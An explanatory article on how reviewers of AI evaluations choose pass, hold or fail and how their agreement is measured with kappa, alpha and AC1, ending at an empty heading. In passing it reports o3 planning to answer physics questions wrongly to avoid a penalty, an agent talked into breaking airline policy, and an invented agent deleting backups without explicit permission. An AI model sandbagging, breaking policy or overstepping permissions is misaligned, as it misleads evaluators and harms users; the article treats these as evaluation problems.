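# Reviewer agreement on ambiguous AI evaluation evidence: choosing between pass, hold and fail

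## What reviewers decide and why evidence can be ambiguous

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, either a language model or an agent built on one (a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself). Evaluators give the system a set of questions or scenarios, record what happens and score the record. Some evaluations measure what a system can do in areas such as hacking or biology, while others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how the results feed a cycle of tests and fixes before the developer decides whether to release the model. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice published with a draft guide by NIST, the US government's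 standards institute.

An evaluation of an agent produces much more than a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full log contains: the agent's initial instructions and tools, its reasoning and tool calls at each step, its final submission, and the grader's decision and rubric. Most agent benchmarks reduce this to success or failure on each task, which hides how the agent got there. For example, a repaired bug counts as a success whether the agent understood the code or copied the patch from the project's history.

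A reviewer then has to decide what the results mean. The evidence packet is everything the reviewer receives for one decision: the requirement, the test results, the transcripts and the known flaws of the test.

A reviewer can give three verdicts. A *pass* means the evidence is good enough to treat the stated requirement as met, and a *fail* means it is good enough to treat the requirement as not met. A *hold* means the evidence doesn't yet justify either, so the decision waits for a stated next step, such as repeating some runs or deciding what a word in the requirement means. Pass and fail are both positive claims that need their own support, so weak evidence for passing a model is not a reason to fail it.

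Reviewers give these verdicts at two levels. An item-level verdict concerns one output, run or transcript, such as whether the airline's customer-service agent granted a refund that company policy rules out in a particular conversation. A model-level verdict concerns the whole system, such as whether the developer may release it or whether it has crossed a danger threshold. The packet for a model-level verdict usually contains many item-level verdicts, but someone still has to decide how many item-level fails are too many and whether the items were the right ones to test.

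### Why every verdict needs a stated requirement

The word "pass" can be misleading in AI evaluation. A model that correctly answers a set of hard questions about viruses has passed in the way a student passes an exam. But if the model is required to be unable to help anyone make a biological weapon, the same answers count towards a fail.

The word "pass" can be confusing in current AI evaluation reporting. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It wrote that its models "pass most tests we can run quickly and easily" on biological knowledge, which is a worrying result. It also wrote of models that may have "passed" a capability threshold, meaning they had become capable enough to call for stronger safeguards. Neither use of the word means that anything is safe.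 A reviewer who reports that "the model passed the biology evaluation" tells the reader almost nothing unless they also state the requirement the model was judged against.

### Four sources of doubt

Reviewers hesitate over a packet of evidence for different reasons, and the reason determines what they should do next. Running more tests, the usual suggestion, helps with only some doubts.

**Missing evidence** is the simplest cause of ambiguity. Logs disappear, time runs out, or nobody wrote the test. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that independent work often needs at least twenty. Benchmarks can also omit whole subjects. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found no coverage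 of evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

More testing reduces this kind of doubt, but how far depends on how rare the feared behaviour is. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning (a round of extra training). Two thousand runs of each typically turn up no failures, so nobody can tell from them whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. The runs do give an upper limit on the failure rate. The rule of three, a rule of thumb that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces through the medical literature, gives this limit as three divided by the number of clean trials. For 2,000 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.15%.

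Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines the limits of running more trials. Kaur compares a worrying harm rate with an acceptable one half its size and calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of the worrying hypothesis if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk is that low, since nobody has good figures. If one is, a larger benchmark of the same kind is the wrong thing to ask for.

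**Conflicting evidence** may or may not yield to more testing. Sometimes the conflict is noise. Language models respond differently from run to run, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how much this matters for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by running each prompt under 20 configurations and having a larger model judge the responses. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 20 in 92.5% of cases, and three runs matched it in 95%. So if two reviewers saw one run each and disagree, a few more runs may well settle it. (The majority of 20 is only a stable answer. A judge with a consistent bias would produce a stable answer as well.)

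Repeating the test doesn't resolve other conflicts, because the two results measure different things. In the τ-Bench Airline benchmark, an agent handles simulated airline customers and has to follow a policy document. Kirgis and colleagues found that two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, looked roughly equal when measured by success in five attempts out of five, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a pushy customer talk it into breaking the policy. More runs would only make both figures more precise, so the reviewer has to check which one the requirement concerns.

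A requirement can be unclear in two ways. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls an instruction *ambiguous* if it gives too little information to fix one interpretation, and *vague* if it does not show where to draw the line. In the paper's example of ambiguity, two careful raters can disagree about whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War.

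The standard example of a vague word is "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when it refers only to emotional harm, it is still vague, because no one has defined where emotional harm begins and many cases are borderline.

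More runs won't help here, because more sentences about Cheeseheads would only produce more divided ratings. Guerdan and colleagues instead suggest adding context to ambiguous items and making definitions less vague. They argue against removing every unclear item, which would be fine for a spelling test, because many people regard judgments of safety and harm as inherently subjective. Removing those items would often remove the subject of the evaluation. Contested definitions are also common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions.

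**A test that may not measure what it is meant to measure** is the most difficult source of doubt, because the packet can still look complete and tidy.

*Reliability* means that the same evidence gets the same verdict when someone scores it again. *Inter-rater* reliability is this consistency between different reviewers, which statisticians measure with several coefficients. Researchers at Princeton note, in a letter about the US standards institute's draft guide, that the institute also uses "reliability" to mean a system's ability to work as required without failure.

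*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues say a score has construct validity to the extent that it gives evidence for a claim about the thing of interest.

Raters can agree on an answer that is wrong. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline that tells raters to mark a comment as derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed list. Careful raters will all give the same answer every time, but if the list is badly chosen, they will all make the same mistakes.

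τ-Bench Airline had a problem of this sort. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs, they found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine the answer key was inconsistent with the policy the agent had to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. With those tasks removed, the average rate of five successes in five attempts, across 13 models, went from 20.8% to 40.0%. Anyone who had responded to the original low scores by running the benchmark another hundred times would have got the wrong number to more decimal places.

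A model can also make a test unreliable by deliberately doing badly, so a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the model was trying. The same paper quotes the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, as it planned to answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

According to Kaur, an evaluation must establish that the sample is large enough, that the test inputs resemble what the system will meet in use, and that good behaviour on the test carries over to other inputs. Running the same test more times enlarges the sample but does not help with the other two requirements. If the test is invalid, the evaluator needs a different test or a more modest claim. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues for the more modest claim when the experiment itself was sound. For example, a test in which a model spots errors planted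 in published laboratory protocols shows that the model can spot such errors, but is not direct evidence of whether it could help a person rescue a failed experiment.

### One packet and three verdicts

The following packet is invented. A company tests an agent with access to a file server in 211 simulated runs of routine office work. The requirement is that "The model must not take unauthorised actions." In 200 runs the logs show nothing wrong. In one run the user asked the agent to free up disk space, and it deleted a folder of old backups. Nobody had told it whether it could delete backups, and it could not have done the job without deleting something. The last ten runs have no logs, and a note in the packet mentions a storage fault on the day of the test.

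Ruth passes the model. She considers an action unauthorised if it falls outside the job the user assigned, and that job was to delete files. She attributes the ten missing logs to the storage fault and sees no reason to think those runs differ from the others.

Tom agrees with Ruth about the backups, but he holds. Nobody has checked the time of the fault against the times of the ten runs, and an agent with access to the server might have caused the gap itself. He next wants someone to compare the times and recover the logs or, if that isn't possible, to repeat the ten runs.

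Irene fails the model. She takes "unauthorised" to mean "without explicit permission", and nobody gave permission to delete backups. The requirement doesn't allow occasional breaches, so one is enough to fail the model, and she doesn't need the missing logs to decide.

None of the three reviewers has been careless. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention and from the distortion that arises when raters must pick one option although two seem reasonable. Closer reading would correct a lapse of attention, but it would not change any of these three decisions.

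Ruth and Tom disagree about whether they may treat missing logs as innocent. They agree on what "unauthorised" means, but Irene defines it differently, so she and Tom would still disagree if every log had survived.

Suppose someone recovers the ten logs and they are clean. Tom's doubt was about missing evidence, so he changes his verdict to a pass. Irene's verdict doesn't change. The panel, which had a pass, a hold and a fail, now has two passes and a fail. Only a ruling on the word "unauthorised" can resolve the remaining disagreement, and whoever owns the requirement has to make it.

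None of the three has asked how strong the evidence from 200 clean runs is. The rule of three puts the breach rate below about 1.5%. An agent that oversteps in 1% of runs would still produce 200 clean logs in a row about 13% of the time, and Kaur calculates that it would take 299 runs to bring that chance under 5%.

How strongly Irene's one breach counts as evidence also depends on which breach rates people care about. If we accept her reading of it, leave aside the ten missing runs and put one breach in 201 runs into Kaur's formula, the result slightly favours a breach rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% agent would probably have overstepped more often. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same breach raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 1.8. Irene can reply that "must not" means never, which would make the arithmetic irrelevant. Ruth can reply that no finite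 number of runs could show "never", so on Irene's terms a model could fail or be held but could not pass. The packet doesn't specify a tolerated rate, so reviewers cannot use it to settle this argument either.

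## Measuring agreement on three verdicts

Ruth, Tom and Irene disagreed about one packet, which isn't enough to show whether a company's reviewers usually disagree. To find out, someone has to give the same packets to at least two reviewers, keep them from conferring and count how often their verdicts match. Counting is easy, but summarizing the counts in one number is harder because statisticians have proposed several coefficients, which can give very different values for the same verdicts.

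The table below uses invented data. Reviewers A and B judged the same 100 packets. Each packet concerned one transcript, so the verdicts are item-level.

| | B passes | B holds | B fails | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| **A holds** | 10 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| **A fails** | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **B's total** | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 40 + 12 + 15 = 67 packets, so their raw agreement is 0.67. Of the 33 disagreements, 31 involve a hold. The other two are contradictions, and in both, A passed a transcript that B failed.

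Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high even when reviewers ignore the evidence. Two reviewers who each choose 98 out of 100 packets at random to pass will agree on about 96% of them.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the reviewers' agreement with the agreement expected if they assigned verdicts at random, each keeping their own proportions. Reviewer A passes 50% of packets, holds 30% and fails 20%, while reviewer B passes 50%, holds 25% and fails 25%. At random, they would both pass a packet 0.50 × 0.50 of the time, both hold it 0.30 × 0.25 of the time and both fail it 0.20 × 0.25 of the time, for a total chance agreement of 0.375.

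kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.67 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.47

A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agree as often as the imaginary pair, 1 means that they always agree, and a negative value means that they agree less often than the pair. Here, A and B's agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

A hundred packets are only a sample, so the figure needs an interval. A common approximation takes the standard error of raw agreement, √(0.67 × 0.33 / 100), and divides it by 0.625, which gives 0.075. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.62. (The approximation treats the chance agreement as known exactly. It also assumes that the packets are independent, so if the 100 transcripts come from only ten scenarios, the true uncertainty is probably larger.)

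Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa lets the analyst set a penalty for each kind. With linear weights, the penalty is 1 for a contradiction and 0.5 for a disagreement involving a hold, so A and B's penalties total 17.5. The imaginary reviewers' penalties would total 42.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 17.5 / 42.5 = 0.59. Quadratic weights cut the penalty for a disagreement involving a hold to 0.25, which raises weighted kappa to 0.70.

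Using these weights means assuming that a hold lies midway between a pass and a fail. That kind of assumption is sensible when the categories are real steps on a scale, as in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), where raters scored AI models for mapping and satellite data by level and their disagreements about ease of access were all between neighbouring levels. But a reviewer who holds a packet because ten logs are missing has not judged it to be halfway to a fail. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa for pass, hold and fail should explain why the order makes sense and give the unweighted value too.

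Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement and pools all reviewers' verdicts. Together A and B gave 200 verdicts: 100 passes, 55 holds and 45 fails. Two verdicts drawn at random from this pool would differ 62.7% of the time.

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement) = 1 − (0.33 / 0.627) = 0.47

This is the *nominal* version of alpha, which ignores any order among the verdicts. For two raters and unordered categories, kappa and alpha are close but not identical, although *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of AI judges, treats them as identical. In this table, kappa is 0.472 and alpha is 0.474. The gap can widen when one reviewer is much stricter than the other, because alpha pools the two sets of verdicts while kappa keeps each reviewer's own proportions.

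Gwet's AC1 defines chance agreement differently. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that reviewers are certain about some cases and guess at the rest, with each option equally likely when they guess. Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so he estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts are spread across the categories. If almost all verdicts fall in one category, the estimated share is very small.

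With two options and a pooled pass rate *p*, the chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the version for more options, which is the sum of each verdict's pooled share times one minus that share, divided by the number of options minus one. For A and B this is (0.500 × 0.500 + 0.275 × 0.725 + 0.225 × 0.775) / 2 = 0.312.

AC1 = (0.67 − 0.312) / (1 − 0.312) = 0.52

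The two assumptions are hard to apply to a format with a hold. Gwet assumes that unsure reviewers guess evenly among pass, hold and fail, but the hold exists so that unsure reviewers don't have to guess. Cohen assumes that the two reviewers hold 30% and 25% of packets at random. Both assumptions are baselines for comparison, not descriptions of how people review.

### More than two reviewers

Cohen's original kappa takes exactly two reviewers. For a larger panel, Fleiss' kappa looks at every pair of reviewers on a packet and counts the share of pairs that agree. When Ruth passed, Tom held and Irene failed, none of their three pairs agreed. After Tom changed his verdict to a pass, one pair in three did. The analyst averages these shares over all packets, works out chance agreement by squaring each verdict's pooled share and adding the squares, and then uses the same formula as for kappa. (Despite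 the name, Gwet points out, Fleiss extended a statistic called Scott's pi, which pools the raters' verdicts as alpha does.)

Fleiss' kappa suits a study in which the same number of reviewers, though not necessarily the same people, judged every packet. Krippendorff's alpha is better when some verdicts are missing, because it uses every packet that has at least two verdicts. Verdicts are often missing, for example because a reviewer is ill or has to stand aside after helping to write the test. A hold is a verdict, and an analyst who codes holds as blanks removes the hardest packets from the calculation.

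Alpha and Fleiss' kappa both average over the panel, which can hide one reviewer who often disagrees with the others. A table of kappas for each pair of reviewers will show this.

### Agreement on each verdict

A single coefficient also doesn't show which verdicts the reviewers agree on. Agreement on one verdict is twice the number of packets on which both gave it, divided by the total number of times either gave it.

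Agreement on passes is 2 × 40 / (50 + 50) = 0.80. On fails it is 2 × 15 / (20 + 25) = 0.67, and on holds it is 2 × 12 / (30 + 25) = 0.44. So when A or B passes a packet, the other reviewer also passes it in four cases out of five. When one of them holds a packet, the other gives it a pass or a fail in more than half of cases.

These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which is higher for more common verdicts. Reviewers who assigned the same mix of verdicts at random would reach 0.50 on passes, 0.27 on holds and 0.22 on fails. Relative to these baselines, A and B agree about as well on fails as on passes. Their agreement is weakest on holds, with or without the correction.

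### Regrouping the same verdicts

People who need a yes or no often merge hold with one of the other verdicts after the reviewers have finished. A company that releases nothing without a pass may count holds as fails, while a team that only has to act on fails may count them as passes. An analyst may instead check only whether the reviewers agree on which packets they can decide, or may drop the held packets.

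| How the analyst groups the verdicts | Packets left | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, hold and fail kept apart | 100 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Hold joined to fail | 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Hold joined to pass | 100 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Hold against decided | 100 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Every packet that either reviewer held dropped | 57 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

No reviewer changed a single verdict between these rows. (Reviewers who had only two options from the start might have judged differently, so the merged rows don't predict what a two-option form would produce.)

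Merging categories cannot lower raw agreement, because it never turns a match into a mismatch. It can lower kappa, because it also raises chance agreement. When the analyst merges pass and fail into a single "decided" category and keeps hold separate, raw agreement rises from 0.67 to 0.69, but chance agreement rises from 0.375 to 0.60, and kappa falls by about half.

The last row is the most likely to mislead. To reach 0.91, the analyst discarded the 43 packets that at least one reviewer found unclear, so the figure measures only whether A and B agree when both are willing to decide. It is close to useless as a measure of agreement on ambiguous evidence. Reviewers can also easily look reliable on this measure by holding everything difficult.

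Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, argues that shifts like these are nearly unavoidable. He proves that, in tables with three or more categories, merging some pair of categories raises kappa and merging some other pair lowers it. His main example comes from Cohen, who had 200 pairs of parents choose which of three personality descriptions best fitted their oldest child. Kappa is 0.492 for the full table and becomes 0.308, 0.524 or 0.560, depending on which two descriptions the analyst merges.

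Merging categories repeatedly can move kappa much further. Warrens also uses a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, which has five categories and a kappa of 0.182. One series of mergers raises kappa to 0.406, and another lowers it to −0.282.

A test that Warrens adapts from earlier work by Schouten predicts whether merging two categories will raise or lower kappa. It divides how often one reviewer chooses one of the categories and the other reviewer chooses the other by how often this would happen by chance. If that ratio is higher than the same ratio for all disagreements together, merging the two categories raises kappa. For A and B, the overall ratio is 0.33 / 0.625 = 0.53.

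- They split between hold and fail on 13 packets, against 12.5 expected by chance, a ratio of 1.04. Merging these verdicts raises kappa.
- They split between pass and hold on 18 packets, against 27.5 expected, a ratio of 0.65. Merging raises kappa here too, though by less.
- They split between pass and fail on 2 packets, against 22.5 expected, a ratio of 0.09. Merging these would lower kappa, which is what setting holds against decided verdicts does.

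The 1.04 means that A and B confuse hold and fail about as often as they would by chance, which matters more than the rise in kappa. Someone should go through those 13 packets with them to find out where each thinks the line is. Warrens similarly argues that a merger that raises kappa may be a sign that people easily confuse the two categories, and that it is perhaps unsound to redesign a scale on statistical grounds alone, because the new scale may be more reliable but make less sense.

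*Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average* (Warrens, 2011) helps to explain the theorem by showing that kappa for the full table is a weighted average of the kappas for its merged versions. With three verdicts, the weight of each merged kappa is one minus its chance agreement. For A and B, the merged kappas are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.23, with weights of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.40, so their average is 0.47. An average lies between its highest and lowest members, so unless the merged kappas are all equal, at least one merger must give a higher figure than the full table and at least one a lower figure. Linearly weighted kappa is also a weighted average, but only over mergers of neighbouring categories (Warrens, 2025, *Cohen's Linearly Weighted Kappa is a Weighted Average of 2×2 Kappas*). This excludes the 0.23, which is why linearly weighted kappa for A and B was 0.59.

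The merged kappas can all be equal, so the "always" in the 2010 title is slightly too strong. *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values* gives a table of 50 cases with the rows 22, 2, 0; 4, 10, 0; and 4, 2, 6. It satisfies the condition in Warrens's theorem, yet its kappa stays at 0.60 whichever two categories are merged. Tables like this need an exact balance among the disagreements, so they are unlikely to occur by chance.

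### When almost every verdict is the same

Safety evaluations often produce hundreds of passes and only a few fails. Kappa can then be very low even when the reviewers agree nearly all the time. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and AI models wrote the rest. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms. Among other things, the scientists judged whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated.

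The two scientists agreed on 84.7% of the 568 criticisms by human reviewers. Kappa was 0.12, which counts as "slight" agreement on the paper's verbal scale, and AC1 was 0.81, which counts as "almost perfect".

The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had marked it correct, and 470 of the human criticisms have two significance ratings, so both scientists marked those 470 as correct. An agreement of 84.7% means they matched on about 481 criticisms in all. They therefore both marked about 11 as not correct and split on about 87.

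Agreement on "correct" is therefore about 0.92, and agreement on "not correct" is 2 × 11 / (2 × 11 + 87) = 0.20. When one scientist found fault with a criticism, the other usually didn't. Raters who marked criticisms at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed about 83% of the time. The scientists agreed only two percentage points more often than that, and the kappa of 0.12 accurately reflects this small improvement over chance.

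For the criticisms written by AI models, raw agreement was 87.6% and AC1 was 0.84, both only three points higher than for the human ones. Kappa was 0.47. By the same arithmetic, the scientists jointly rejected 25 of these 340 criticisms and split on 42, so their agreement on "not correct" was 0.54. They agreed much better on which AI criticisms were faulty than on which human ones were, but of the three published statistics, only kappa differs much between the two groups.

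The scientists were instructed to mark a criticism as not correct if they had "any slight doubt", so the category included false claims, unclear claims and claims they merely wondered about. Even careful experts could easily doubt different things. The scientists also had no joint training session beforehand.

### The dispute over AC1

Gwet uses a simple model to show why he thinks kappa goes wrong. Suppose two reviewers are each right 90% of the time on good and bad transcripts alike, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of transcripts, whatever the mix of good and bad. If half of the transcripts are bad, their kappa is 0.64, but if 1% are bad, it is 0.07. Gwet argues that a statistic describing the reviewers shouldn't fall so far when only the mix of transcripts has changed. AC1 is also 0.64 when half are bad, and it is 0.78 when 1% are bad.

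*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) supports the same position with data. Gwet is one of its co-authors. Pairs of clinicians interviewed psychiatric patients in Thailand and recorded whether each had any of a dozen personality disorders. Across the disorders and pairs, kappa ranged from 0 to 1.00, while AC1 ranged only from 0.752 to 1.000. One pair agreed that seven of eight patients did not have avoidant personality disorder and disagreed on the eighth, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.858. A kappa that depends so heavily on one patient is not much use to a clinic, and the paper recommends using AC1 instead of kappa, or at least alongside it.

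Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to the formula itself. Gwet treats 2*p*(1 − *p*) as the probability of agreeing by chance, but for two independent raters with the same pass rate *p*, it is the probability that they disagree. Chance agreement becomes more likely as verdicts become more lopsided, so a score that corrects for it should fall if raw agreement stays the same, but AC1 rises.

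They give a convincing example in which two raters each pass 90% of cases and never fail the same one. Raw agreement is 80%, the lowest those pass rates allow. Kappa is −0.11, and AC1 is 0.76. If the raters had assigned verdicts at random with the same pass rates, AC1 would have been 0.78.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study marked about 90% of the human criticisms as correct. If both raters used the two labels at the same rate, the lowest possible AC1 was about 0.77, and marking at random at that rate would have given 0.79. Their AC1 was 0.81, which is too close to those values to support a label like "almost perfect".

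The dispute is partly about what reviewers do when they are unsure. If they choose each verdict with equal probability, as in Gwet's model, then a run of shared passes is good evidence that the transcripts were clear, and kappa understates how much the reviewers agree beyond chance. But a tired reviewer at the end of a long batch is more likely to pass whatever comes next, and if two reviewers share that habit, AC1 overstates their agreement.

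How to interpret a low kappa also depends on what the reader wants to know. On the set in which 1% of transcripts are bad, Gwet's two reviewers each fail about 11% of the transcripts, and when one fails a transcript, the other also fails it only about one time in six. Most of those fails are mistakes. A reader who wants to know how accurate the reviewers are in general can fairly complain that a kappa of 0.07 makes them look hopeless. But a safety team acts on the fails, so for them the low kappa is a fair warning.

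AC1 alone is a poor choice for safety reviews. It can be reported alongside kappa, but agreement on fails addresses the safety team's question more directly than either statistic. Comparing kappas from two sets of packets with very different shares of fails is also unwise, since that difference in shares can by itself make the kappas differ.

Some researchers leave kappa out when most verdicts are the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a paper on AI judges, omits it from its human checks and uses raw agreement, AC1 and a related coefficient. In one check, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 examples, but that figure alone doesn't show how their answers were distributed. Kappa would be about 0.96 if the agreements were split evenly between two answers, but 0 if all 49 were on the same answer, in which case the check wouldn't show whether the annotators could recognise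 an exception.

Kappa is undefined when both reviewers give every packet the same verdict, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Published papers have reported inconsistent values in cases where they should have written "undefined". Wongpakaran and colleagues report a kappa of 1.000 for a pair of clinicians who found no narcissistic personality disorder in any of 19 patients. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* reports 0.00 for an item on which its raters agreed on all 14 models.

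### Labels such as "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide for practitioners. The scale has some use, because most readers don't know whether 0.47 is good, and shared labels at least stop authors from choosing their own adjectives.

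The bands differ between scales, though. Wongpakaran and colleagues list three scales, on which a kappa of 0.78 is "substantial", "good" or "excellent". A kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on two of them and "poor" on the third.

The labels also change with the choices an analyst makes before applying them. Agreement between A and B is "moderate" on the full table, "fair" when pass and fail are combined and compared with hold, and "almost perfect" when the held packets are dropped. Even without regrouping, the interval of 0.32 to 0.62 runs from "fair" to "substantial". Applying the labels to AC1 is more misleading still, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same data. Vach and Gerke say that researchers should not do this, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

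A fixed label also does not reflect how serious the disagreements are. If A and B had disagreed 33 times between pass and fail, their raw agreement would still be 0.67, and their kappa could still fall under the same label. A company might reasonably accept 31 disagreements about whether to wait for more evidence, but it would want to review every case where one reviewer chose pass and the other chose fail.

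### What to publish

The full table, with all nine counts and each reviewer's totals, is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can then compute whatever coefficient they prefer in a few minutes and regroup the verdicts to suit their own decision. irrCAC, a free package for the statistical language R, calculates kappa, alpha, AC1 and several other coefficients directly from such a table. Readers can't recover the counts from a kappa of 0.47 alone. With more than two reviewers, the equivalent is a list of every reviewer's verdict on every packet.

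The agreement on each verdict, above all on fails, should appear next to the table. Anyone who adds a summary coefficient should name it, explain how they treated the holds and give an interval. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) is a reasonable model for skewed safety data. It reports alpha for the AI judges as a group, kappa for each pair and raw agreement, so readers can tell real inconsistency from an effect of skewed labels.

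A report should list contradictions separately and state their direction. A and B had two in 100 packets, and A was more lenient both times. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 0.2% to 7%, so a small count in 100 packets does not establish that contradictions are rare. The report should also give the rate among the 57 packets that both reviewers decided, 3.5%, because frequent holds leave fewer chances for a contradiction.

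Intervals matter most for model-level verdicts, since few organisations review a hundred models. If two panels judged ten models and agreed in about the same proportions as A and B, the approximate interval for kappa would run from 0.01 to 0.94, and the approximation is unreliable with so few cases. A list of the ten pairs of verdicts, with the reasons for each, is more informative than any coefficient.

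## Setting the boundaries between pass, hold and fail

Reviewers A and B confused hold with fail about as often as expected by chance, so they need a defined boundary between the two. One way to set that boundary, and the one between pass and hold, is to assign a penalty to each verdict.

### Boundaries from costs

Let *p* be the probability that the model breaches the requirement, given everything in the packet. *F* is the loss from a wrong pass, such as releasing an agent that deletes customers' files. *G* is the loss from a wrong fail, such as retraining an agent that had nothing wrong with it. *h* is the loss from a hold, which covers the delay and the extra work. The losses can be measured in any common unit, because only their ratios matter.

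A pass is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p*F. A fail is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)G. A hold costs h either way. A reviewer who wants the lowest expected cost should:

- pass when *p* is below h/F
- fail when *p* is above 1 − h/G
- hold when *p* is in between.

Suppose that a wrong pass costs 20 and a wrong fail costs 4. The boundaries then depend on the cost of holding:

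| Cost of a hold | Pass when *p* is below | Fail when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3.33 or more | 0.167 | 0.167 |

As the penalty for holding, h, increases, the hold range shrinks from both ends. It vanishes when h reaches FG/(F + G), which is 80/24 or about 3.33 here. At or above that value, the reviewer chooses only between pass and fail, and the single boundary is G/(F + G).

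Suppose two reviewers have read the same packet and both put *p* at 0.10. The expected loss is 2 for a pass and 3.6 for a fail. If one reviewer puts the loss from a hold at 1, she should hold. If the other puts it at 3 because a customer is waiting, he should pass. Since they already agree about the evidence, they need to discuss how much the customer's wait matters rather than reread the transcripts.

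Weighing delay differently can't lead one reviewer to pass a packet and another to fail it, though. A reviewer who passes a packet must expect a pass to do less harm than a fail, a reviewer who fails it must expect the reverse, and h plays no part in that comparison. So if both reviewers are following the rule, they must differ about *p*, about how F compares with G, or about what the requirement says. Ruth and Irene, who passed and failed the file-server agent, disagreed about the meaning of "unauthorised".

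The idea of pricing a refusal to decide is an old one. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of them badly worn. He assigned costs in advance to the consequences of the machine's decisions, including a decision to reject a character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Later, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it rejects. (A "reject" in this literature means that the machine declines to classify something, so it corresponds to a hold and not to a fail.)

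The computer scientist Yiyu Yao extended the idea to a general theory of three-way decisions, with acceptance, rejection (which here does mean a fail) and a deferred decision between them. Yao's page of papers on the theory describes two thresholds that come from the losses associated with the three options.

### What the cost of a hold includes

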